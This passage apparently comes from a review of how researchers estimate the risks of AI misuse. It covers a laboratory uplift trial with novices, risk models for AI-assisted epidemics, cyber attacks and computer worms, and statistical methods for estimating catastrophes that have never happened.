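These numbers are too small to show much. If one more person in the AI group had succeeded and one fewer in the other group, the AI group would have come out ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them.

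*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. The tasks were much harder than those rates implied. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

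After the trial, the researchers calculated how likely a trial of this size was to detect an effect, given the internet group's 6.6% success rate. If AI doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12%, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting the difference. If AI raised the rate to 17%, the chance was about 75%. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore very weak evidence that AI made no difference.

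The trial still rules out some large effects. Four of the 77 people using AI succeeded, so the true success rate for similar novices using those models is unlikely to be above 13%, and the 40% in the original plan is not credible. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from a success rate 10 percentage points lower with AI to one 7 points higher.

The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is less convincing than the measure they had registered in advance. Someone quoting the trial selectively could cite either "5.2% against 6.6%" or "1.4 times".

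There were other signs of a modest benefit. On one of the tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. These 22 results are far from independent, though, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

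The setting made the work easier in some ways than it would be for a real attacker, and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to find suppliers, and never had to combine the tasks into one process. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help.

### Why the written tests and the laboratory disagree

With AI, novices were about four times as accurate on written tasks but no more likely to finish the laboratory sequence. Part of the difference arises because the written tests gave credit for each correct answer, while the laboratory trial counted only people who completed all three tasks, so many could have improved without being counted.

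How much a model helps also depends on the user. Experts write the questions in biology tests, using technical terms and including the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that people don't get all the help a model could give them, even on tasks done entirely on a computer.

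In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, so better training in using the models might have helped. But participants who used the models more did not do better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check. This result is hard to interpret, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

Some of the knowledge may also be hard to put into text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, the AI group came to think that the models had helped them less, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

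### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire through practice or from a teacher and find hard to write down. Many biosecurity researchers think terrorists have not made sophisticated biological weapons mainly because they lack it. In this view, a novice could not carry out the steps even if an AI system explained every one. New students often need months to get an experiment to work even under supervision, and written instructions usually need adjusting before they work in another laboratory.

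Others think this barrier is lower than it looks. According to Righetti, much of the evidence for it comes from weapons programs of the 1980s and 1990s, and laboratory methods have become simpler since then. In 2025, Brent and McKelvey reported that current models can guide users through the recovery of a live virus. Anterola and colleagues cite this work and new systems that connect AI to laboratory robots, but point out that none of it demonstrates the whole process of making a weapon. Even when a model gives good guidance, a novice may not succeed by following it.

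Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to make a known virus outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could do it with online resources.

The laboratory trial gives some support to each side. The researchers had expected one task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher or AI. That counts against the idea that novices can't acquire manual skills alone. But only about 6% of all participants completed the central sequence, so the work as a whole was very hard for them.

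On another task, the models caused problems by often giving participants incorrect designs and recommending the wrong materials. These mistakes came from gaps in the models' knowledge rather than participants' lack of manual skill, and newer models may already make fewer of them. If so, the 2025 results underestimate what novices can do now, even if AI is no better at teaching manual skills. Repeating the trial with newer models and more participants would be the most direct way to find out.

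### From a test result to the risk of an attack

Even a clear result from a laboratory trial would not show how much more likely AI had made an attack. Righetti, also a senior author of the laboratory trial, estimates this for one narrow threat, in which a person or group of up to five starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

His model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with suitable education and money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would get past the practical obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. He estimates them from past terrorist plots, records of natural epidemics, interviews and a survey of forecasters.

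He then supposes that two trials have found large effects. In one, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In the other, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel judges satisfactory. The table shows what he changes in the model if nobody adds new safeguards.

| Quantity | Before | After | Basis for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
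| Science graduates who could make the virus | 1% | 11% | the supposed trial result |
| Biologists with doctorates who could | 20% | 40% | assumption |
| Other people who could | 0.1% | 1% | assumption |
| Able graduates who would try in a year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million | assumption |
| Other able people who would try | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million | assumption |
| **Annual chance of such an epidemic** | **0.15%** | **1.0%** | calculated |

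Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and he values the increase at about $100 billion. The number of people able to carry out an attack grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold, because he thinks biologists with doctorates are more likely to attempt one than the graduates who make up most of those newly able to.

Much of the increase depends on the assumptions rather than on the supposed laboratory result. With his central values, changing only the first row of the table gives an annual chance of about 0.5%. The rest of the increase assumes that AI also helps other people and encourages more of them to try. That is plausible, but neither trial would measure it.

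The uncertainty is large even if one accepts the model. Righetti's 90% interval for the annual chance after the change runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the report, and their median estimates were 0.1% before the change and 0.6% after it. The summary on GovAI's website gives the reviewers' figures as Righetti's conclusion, so anyone quoting the report should check whose estimate they have.

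The laboratory trial did not show the 10-point rise used in the model. Its rough upper limit for the rise was 7 points, on separate and partly simplified tasks. If a 7-point rise carried over to the full process, the annual chance would be about 0.4% by the same calculation, more than double the baseline. The trial therefore gives some reassurance about the largest effects, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one that would still matter.

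### Why there is still no numerical threshold

AI companies' safety policies describe the level of biological capability that calls for stronger safeguards in words such as "significantly help", not in numbers. Anterola and colleagues tried to replace these words with a number that an outside auditor could check, as they had done for cyber attacks, but concluded that the evidence was too limited to set one.

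Researchers can compare estimates about cyber attacks with records of real intrusions. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are no comparable figures for how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm a success causes. Experts can estimate these figures, as Righetti did, but nobody can test the estimates against outcomes. His estimates help show which assumptions matter, but an auditor would need a measurement that two people could repeat and agree on.

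Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that isn't saturated, that several organizations accept, and that covers the whole path from idea to attack. No existing test meets all three conditions. The Virology Capabilities Test meets the first two but covers only part of the path. Anthropic's trials cover more of it, but other organizations can't repeat them.

They do describe a possible future threshold. It would require evidence that AI at least doubles the chance of success, for example, and that the gain comes from the stages that now stop most people, such as obtaining materials and doing the physical work. Better answers to written questions would not be enough, since models already outscore experts on those. Applying the threshold would require separate estimates of how much AI helps at each difficult stage, which no group of experts has yet published.

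## Calculating expected harm from a chain of steps

Most published figures for harm from the misuse of AI come from a calculation like Righetti's estimate for epidemics. Analysts split an attack into steps, give each step a probability, multiply the probabilities together, and then multiply by the number of attempts and the damage per success. Cyber attacks are a good case for examining this method because records exist for some of the inputs.

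### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an attack has five steps, with success chances of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. All five have to work, so the chance that a whole attempt succeeds is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0045

or 0.45%. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and each success causes $2 million in damage, the expected harm is $9 million a year.

An AI system that raised the chance of success at the first step from 90% to 100% would raise the overall chance from 0.45% to 0.5%, an increase of a ninth. Raising the chance at the fourth step from 10% to 20% would double the overall risk. Help at one step can multiply the risk by at most one divided by that step's current chance of success, which is about 1.1 for the first step and 10 for the fourth. So an excellent test result on a step that is already easy is weak evidence that the threat has grown.

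Modest help with several steps can raise the risk more. If AI raised each of the last four probabilities by a fifth, for example from 0.5 to 0.6, the risk would slightly more than double. A test of any single step might easily miss the change.

Errors multiply in the same way. Someone who sets all five chances 1.5 times too high will overstate the risk by a factor of 7.6. A sceptic can also make almost any risk look small by listing more steps. Eight steps with a chance of 0.7 each give a total chance of less than 6%, but that estimate is valid only if the attack needs all eight.

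Attackers often have more than one way to complete a step. If two independent routes each work with a chance of 0.1, the attacker fails only when both fail, so the chance of success is

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19

Adding a second route at the fourth step would therefore raise the risk of the whole attack from 0.45% to about 0.86%. An analyst who thinks of only one route will underestimate the risk, and nobody can be sure of having thought of every route.

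### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying the average chances of success at each step can badly underestimate the chance of completing them all when the same people tend to succeed at every step. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance of succeeding at each of two steps, while the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the skilled half complete both steps 81% of the time and the unskilled half 1% of the time, so the true figure is 41%. With five such steps, multiplying the averages gives about 3%, while the true figure is about 30%.

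The mistake is to use the average chance across all attackers for the second step. Nine in ten of those who complete the first step are skilled, so their average chance of completing the second is 0.82, and 0.5 × 0.82 gives the correct 0.41. Analysts can avoid the error by estimating each step's probability for attackers who have completed the earlier ones.

When an attacker can choose between alternative routes, ignoring dependence overestimates the chance of success. If the same mix of attackers needed only one of two routes to work, treating the routes as independent would give a success chance of 0.75. The true chance would be 0.59, because the unskilled attackers tend to fail at both.

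### The SaferAI method

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, published a six-step method for building such estimates.

1. Choose scenarios. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their categories for cyber attacks allow 560 combinations, and they keep a few that are plausible, common in past records and likely to change with AI.
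2. Build a risk model for each scenario. It contains the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate the baseline for each quantity from statistics, incident reports and expert review.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable results that stand in for what an AI system can do. So far these are mostly benchmark scores.
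5. Estimate the uplift. Experts judge what each quantity would be if attackers had an AI system that could reliably do benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Aggregate the estimates into a figure for the whole scenario, with a range.

In the third step, the researchers tested their reviewers by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but they tested only one person.

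The fifth step depends most on judgement, because no data connect a benchmark score with the number of successful break-ins to computer networks. Experts give a *three-point estimate* for each quantity, consisting of a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values. They also state how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. One expert might put the chance of a step at 0.1, with a range of 0.05 to 0.3 and 80% confidence.

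The procedure for collecting these estimates is called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and reasons as a group. Each expert can then revise their estimates, and the researchers combine the final estimates.

To combine the ranges, the researchers use *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer picks a random value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, favoring the more likely values, and calculates the harm. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Multiplying all the lowest values together, and then all the highest, would give too wide a range. For example, if the probabilities of three steps are independent and each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, their product ranges from 0.001 to 0.064, but each extreme has only a one in eight chance of occurring.

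That reasoning fails when the estimates share a source of error. If testers didn't bring out an AI system's best performance, every estimate based on its score will be too low. Murray and colleagues haven't included this possibility, though they expect it would outweigh every other input. They also don't account for routes to success they didn't think of. Their ranges cover uncertainty about the average harm of an attack but not the variation between attacks, so the method probably underestimates harm that comes mostly from a few enormous events.

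### Nine kinds of cyber attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs (sending fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away money or passwords) to espionage by the most capable states. Some papers cite the study under the name of a co-author, Barrett.

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts considered only one scenario, in which criminals steal and lock a small firm's files and demand a ransom. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, then reconsider all 50 estimates. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

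With AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025, the estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase. The estimates rose significantly further for a hypothetical AI that could do every task in the two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. AI is already close to that on Cybench, which Anterola and colleagues rejected as an indicator in July 2026 because the top score was about 93%. Both benchmarks test hacking rather than the ability to deceive people, so the large increase for phishing is based on an indirect indicator.

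The size of the uplift depended heavily on who estimated it. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total harm than the language model did, and the gap could exceed a factor of ten. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were as much as 70% lower. These differences compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If three quantities are each half as large, their product is only an eighth as large.

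It isn't clear which group was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues think the language model may have underestimated the total. But one human expert gave a value one third of the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

In two scenarios, espionage by top states and ransomware attacks on large firms, the estimated harm fell when attackers had AI. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the fall, however, came from how the simulation treats ranges. For quantities such as damage, it uses the formula

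average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $2 million, with a range of $1 million to $30 million, so the average is $6.5 million. The language model then estimates a most likely value of $3 million, with a narrower range of $2 million to $6 million. The average falls to $3.3 million, even though the most likely damage is higher with AI. Murray and colleagues found that the language model tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline. This may also have reduced some of the increases in the other scenarios.

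They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their finding that neither skill nor volume explains the increase across all scenarios is more useful. AI also affects how many people attack and how much damage they do, so a capability test measures only part of its effect.

### Computer worms

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates how much additional damage AI could cause by helping people make worms that destroy or lock data. Its model has three main parts: how many people and groups can make such a worm, how many of those would release it, and how much damage it would do.

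They conclude that the lack of one ingredient holds most attackers back, which they call an "elite exploit", meaning code that takes over widely used software without the user doing anything. In April 2017, a group published exploits of this kind that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms. This suggests that the rest of the work was comparatively easy. But states carried out the recent major worm attacks, so the episode is weaker evidence about what a lone hacker could do with the same code.

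Halstead and Righetti cite the years from 1998 to 2005 as evidence of willingness, because individual hackers then regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. They estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worst-case versions of either could have done around $100 billion. Their WannaCry figure is a tenth of the high estimate in the survey of cybercrime costs that they wrote with Lukosiute, so even the historical inputs are quite uncertain.

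They then asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters to imagine a trial in which an open-weight AI system with no safeguards enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. Each round of the survey had 17 to 21 respondents.

| Estimate | Effect of AI, if the imagined trial result were real |
|---|---|
| Risk model: expected damage from the first major worm in a year | rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion |
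| Respondents' direct estimate: chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 | roughly triples |
| Respondents' direct estimate: total expected damage from worms in 2026 | rises two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars |

The first and last estimates aren't fully consistent. If total damage reached $20 billion after rising two- to fivefold, AI would account for $10 billion to $16 billion of it, which is at or above the top of the risk model's range. One reason may be that the risk model includes only the first major worm in a year. All the estimates have wide confidence intervals, and Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat them as order-of-magnitude guides.

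The respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed strongly about how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. Experts can agree on a product while disagreeing about the numbers multiplied to get it. For example, one expert may think that 10,000 people could make a worm and one in 1,000 of them would release it, while another thinks that 100 could and one in ten would. Both expect ten attackers. But if AI made another 1,000 people capable of making a worm, the first expert would expect one more attacker and the second would expect 100 more.

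These results also depend on the condition that AI provides this much help, which it may not. If the chance of that in a given year were 20%, an increase of $5 billion would become an expected increase of $1 billion. The median expert thought AI would reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but both groups answered before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late. They still don't think the condition has been met, because nobody has publicly released a model of that level without strong safeguards.

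### Where the $67.9 billion comes from

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to an AI model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. They divide cybercrime into ten types and multiply four numbers for each. For phishing, they assume that criminals make 80 million attempts a year and that AI adds 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of the added attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. The table combines the ten types into three groups.

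| Type of crime | Harm without AI | Attempts added by AI | Success rate without AI | Success rate of added attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-volume, mostly low-skill crime | $260 billion | 10–20% | 10–20% | 12–30% | $49.65 billion |
| Extortion of large companies | $150 billion | 10% | 50% | 60% | $18 billion |
| Elite and state-level attacks | $90 billion | 2–5% | 10–20% | 0.1–1% | $0.25 billion |

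The harm without AI adds up to $500 billion, the central estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues. Anterola and colleagues chose the attempts, success rates and damage for each type to reach this total. They didn't find independent evidence that criminals make 80 million phishing attempts a year. As they acknowledge, low-skill crime accounts for 73% of the added harm because of how they divided the total. If they had assigned half of the $260 billion to elite and state-level attacks instead, the added harm would be about $43 billion.

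The researchers also assumed the number of added attempts and most of the success rates. They recommend the SaferAI method but haven't carried out its expert survey or simulation, so each input is a single number without a range.

The 60% success rate for extortion is an exception, because it comes from a test on AISI's simulated network in which six of ten attempts were completed. But the simulation had no defenders, so it is a poor guide to how often real attacks on large companies would succeed. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the rate by multiplying the probabilities of success at each step of an attack, which gives 8.4%. They report the sevenfold gap and use the higher figure.

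This choice has little effect on the total. The calculation still gives $49.9 billion for an AI model that never completes the simulated network, because most of the added harm comes from crimes that require much less skill, such as phishing. Many older AI models can write a convincing phishing email. The $67.9 billion figure compares Mythos Preview with a world without AI, so it doesn't measure how much harm releasing Mythos Preview would add, given the tools criminals already have.

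The estimate also assumes that only the added attempts have the higher success rates, which implies that existing criminals would not use AI. If their existing attempts at low-skill crime and extortion succeeded at the same rates, Anterola and colleagues' inputs would give an added harm of $164 billion, more than twice the figure they call an upper bound.

| Change to the calculation | Added harm per year |
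|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| The AI model never completes the simulated network | $49.9 billion |
| Success rate for extortion is 8.4% | $52.4 billion |
| Better defense cancels half of the added low-skill crime | $43.1 billion |
| Existing criminals get the higher success rates too | $164.4 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |

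The central calculation leaves out defensive uses of AI. Anterola and colleagues test this omission by canceling some or all of the added low-skill crime, and point out that about $18 billion in added harm would remain even if defenders canceled all of it. But better defenses would also stop some of the attacks that criminals already make. If defensive AI reduced all cybercrime harm by 12%, the total would return to $500 billion and AI's net effect would be zero.

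### Which conclusion survives

Anterola and colleagues most firmly defend the conclusion that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion a year in harm, before subtracting the benefits of defense. This conclusion holds up well. With a $500 billion baseline, it would be false only if AI increased phishing attempts by about 0.3% instead of 20%, with equally small increases for the other crimes. With the lowest baseline, the increase in phishing attempts would have to be below about 1.5%.

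But this conclusion is weak, because a 0.2% rise in cybercrime damage would be enough to support it. The same calculation also puts models that can't complete the simulated network far above $1 billion, so it gives no reason to treat Mythos Preview differently from them. It also doesn't show that Mythos Preview meets California's definition of catastrophic risk, since most of the estimated harm comes from millions of small crimes rather than a single incident.

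The $67.9 billion figure is not a reliable forecast, and the analysis doesn't support any conclusion about net harm. Anterola and colleagues also calculate that giving access only to vetted customers would reduce the added harm to $0.32 billion, but this estimate depends heavily on two percentages for which they have no source. They assume that vetting leaves low-skill amateurs with 0.1% of the exposure that public access would give them, and the most capable states with 9%. They present these percentages as targets for auditors to check. If the true values were a little over three times higher, the added harm would exceed $1 billion.

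### Whether the numbers are worth having

Murray and colleagues argue that people can notice when a numerical prediction is wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and damage hardly changes, its makers have to review their inputs. A company that predicts AI will "significantly" help attackers can claim to have been right after almost any outcome. Nuclear power and aviation moved from verbal to numerical risk assessment partly for such reasons.

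Numbers also make disagreements easier to locate. In the worm study, the survey showed that the main disputes came from two inputs, which further research could address. The problems with the $67.9 billion estimate are visible because Anterola and colleagues published every input, so a critic can change one and recalculate, which would be impossible if they had only called the harm "severe".

Critics can object that the numbers look more precise than the evidence allows. Engineers who assess a reactor have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, while much of the input for AI is guesswork. Readers may also remember "$67.9 billion" and forget the assumptions behind it. Analysts usually respond by publishing ranges and comparing several methods, as Halstead and Righetti do. They consider an uncertain number a useful addition to qualitative judgement and better than intuition alone.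 It would also be more honest to round Anterola and colleagues' three-digit result to "tens of billions of dollars, before counting better defenses", although even the rounded figure depends on their assumptions.

A wide range can still be enough for a decision. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and prevents most of the damage from worms is worth buying whether that damage is $1 billion or $10 billion.

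Using real events to correct the estimates is harder. An extra $67.9 billion is about 14% of the $500 billion baseline, and existing statistics couldn't reliably detect even a 20% rise. A single SaferAI risk model can also take each expert up to a month of part-time work, and the survey on worms was out of date within months.

Smaller predictions are easier to test. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions of uplift trial results before the trials take place. One of their models predicts that each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks once AI can do all the tasks in BountyBench, and they expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to see. If AI reaches that level and the firms see no increase, that would count against the model. An increase would be harder to interpret, because AI systems, defenses and criminal groups are all changing at once.

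## Estimating harms that have never happened

Estimates of the damage from AI-enabled computer worms could start from worms already released. Claims that AI could kill millions of people, or everyone, have no such starting point. Someone checking these claims can still learn something from the fact that no such catastrophe has happened, from smaller events of the same kind, and from how other fields have estimated harms without precedent.

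### Fifty years without an event

Surgeons have a simple rule for complications they haven't seen yet. If *n* operations in a row have gone well, the chance of the complication is, with 95% confidence, no more than about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule of three for any *n* above 30. It approximates an exact formula, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small medical trials:

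upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true chance were at this limit, a run of *n* operations without the complication would happen only 5% of the time.

If we count years instead of operations, 50 years without an event give an upper limit of about 6% a year. That rules out very high rates but does little to distinguish between lower ones. The probability of 50 years without an event would be about 61% if the true chance were 1% a year, and almost 100% if it were one in a million a year. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the higher one at 38%, a small change given that the rates differ by a factor of 10,000. Lowering the upper limit to one in a thousand a year would take 3,000 years without an event.

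People who want a single estimate instead of a limit often use Laplace's rule of succession, which divides the number of events plus one by the number of years plus two. For 50 years without an event, that gives 1/52, or 1.9%. Another standard method gives about 1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that such default methods can give different estimates, and recommends using whatever else is known about the event. It also warns against using the 95% limit as a cautious estimate, because doing so can make the results of later calculations less cautious.

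*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several cautious limits on risk. Suppose there are ten kinds of accident, and none has happened in 50 years. Adding ten limits of 6% a year suggests a 60% chance of some accident each year, which is absurd after 50 years without any. The same record limits the total chance for all ten kinds to 6% a year.

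### When the old record doesn't apply

All of these calculations assume that the chance has stayed the same throughout the record. If a harm requires a kind of AI system that has existed for three years, the previous 47 years show only what people did without such systems. Three years without the harm give an upper limit of 63% a year, which rules out very little. If developers released the first such system last month, the record gives no useful limit.

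The longest record anyone uses in this debate is the survival of the human species. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years to limit how high the yearly extinction rate could be. If that rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). At a rate of one in 87,000 a year, humans would have had only a 10% chance of lasting this long, and at one in 14,000, about a one-in-a-million chance. Counting the two million years of the genus *Homo* lowers the rate that gives a 10% chance to one in 870,000.

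These limits apply only to natural dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least one in 3,000, more than four times their loosest limit. The risk researcher Seth Baum also cautions that old dangers may be worse now because modern civilization is fragile in new ways (cited in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025, *Extinction of the human species*).

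The limits are still useful for checking claims that mix old and new causes. Anyone who says that a natural disease has a one in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year has to explain how modern conditions made the risk 14 to 870 times larger. But humanity's 200,000 years of survival don't show whether the risk from AI is low or high, because capable AI has existed for only the last few of those years.

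### What survivors can learn from surviving

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that historical records understate how often the most destructive events happen, because people can only look back on a past that humans survived. In its example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Among the possible worlds where humans survive the period, only about 9% had an eruption. Survivors who took 9% for the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

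Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) made a similar argument about events that would destroy the Earth in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, and looked for a limit that this effect couldn't bias. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the effect changes their own limits, and found a change of less than a factor of two if the ability to study the past could have arisen early by chance. The bias becomes severe only if that ability needs a long and almost fixed time to develop. They find this implausible, partly because signs of modern human behavior appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

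Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the correction altogether. The survivors in the volcano example don't know the true chance of an eruption, and their survival is evidence about it, because people are more likely to survive where eruptions are rare. Over a long record, this effect cancels the bias. Thomas illustrates the point with ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. Their reaching 100 is good evidence for the diet if a researcher picked them at random in their youth, but it shows nothing about the diet if the researcher went looking for centenarians.

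This dispute makes little difference to claims about AI, because the relevant record is too short to reassure anyone. Survivorship bias also can't explain the absence of smaller disasters, since an AI-enabled attack that killed 10,000 people would have left plenty of witnesses.

### When a few events cause most of the harm

Smaller events can help to estimate larger ones, but taking their average may badly understate the risk. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few very large events make up much of the total harm. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the smallest event has size *m* and the chance that an event is larger than *x* is

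(*m* ÷ *x*)^α

The exponent α determines how quickly large events become rare. If α is above 1, the average event size is α ÷ (α − 1) times the minimum size.

| Exponent | Median event | Average event | Share of all harm from the largest 1% of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 × minimum | 2 × minimum | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 × minimum | 3 × minimum | 22% |
| 1.1 | 1.9 × minimum | 11 × minimum | 66% |
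| 1 or below | 2 × minimum or more | infinite | – |

The typical event hardly differs between the first three rows, so someone who has seen only typical events can't tell which row applies. With an exponent of 1.1, events with losses more than 35 times the minimum cause 70% of the harm in the long run, but a record of 50 events contains only one of them on average, and more than a third of such records contain none. In the records that contain none, the average loss is about 3.4 times the minimum, while the true average is 11 times the minimum.

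Average harm cannot be infinite, because the finite amount of property and number of people put a ceiling on the harm any event can do. If the exponent is 1 or below, the average depends on where that ceiling is. With an exponent of 0.5, raising the ceiling a hundredfold raises the average tenfold, even if every event so far has been far below both ceilings.

Extreme value methods use only the largest events in a record, such as the highest flood of each year or every loss above a threshold. Under fairly general conditions, these values approximately follow one family of curves, so an analyst can estimate the curve from the data and extend it beyond the largest event seen. After the North Sea flood of 1953, Dutch planners used less than a century of sea-level records to estimate the height of a flood expected once in 10,000 years.

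Fitting a curve to past losses is better than taking an average, but it assumes that the process doesn't change and that the largest events arise in the same way as smaller ones. Wind and tide will still cause storm surges in 2050, but an AI-enabled pandemic would not arise in the same way as today's online fraud, so a curve fitted to fraud losses can't show how likely such a pandemic is. Estimates based on few events are also very uncertain. If 50 events suggest an exponent of 1.1, the 95% interval is roughly 0.8 to 1.4, and the average could be anything from 3.5 times the minimum to infinite.

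Extrapolating from small events to large ones works best for asteroids. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that criticizes attempts to estimate the probability of extinction from AI, accepts such estimates for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can infer from them how often large ones occur, and can use data from nuclear tests to estimate what size would cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers can also track the asteroids themselves. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, they have tracked 95% of those more than a kilometer across, and the estimated chance that one hits the Earth in the coming century is one in 120,000.

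### When the reasoning may be wrong

Without a record, people rely on arguments, and arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start with a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full chance also includes the cases in which it isn't:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

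X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance if it is. The second term of the formula is then one in a million. The first term adds only about one in a billion, which is the report's figure, so the total is about a thousand times what the report gives.

The chance that the report is wrong is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that medical journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Even in hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Errors can also come from the scientific model itself. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4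 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 megatons because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. In 1999 physicists calculated that the risk from one type of exotic matter at an American collider was less than two in a billion per year. They reasoned that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions in space without destroying the stars. The calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the calculated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of an even lower risk, below 10^−40, at the later Large Hadron Collider.

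The American collider had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom argued that its safety analysis ignored survivorship. Their corrected upper limit on the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original. A flaw in a reassuring argument therefore doesn't mean that the danger is real. If Thomas is right about survivorship, Tegmark and Bostrom may also have been wrong to call the omission a flaw.

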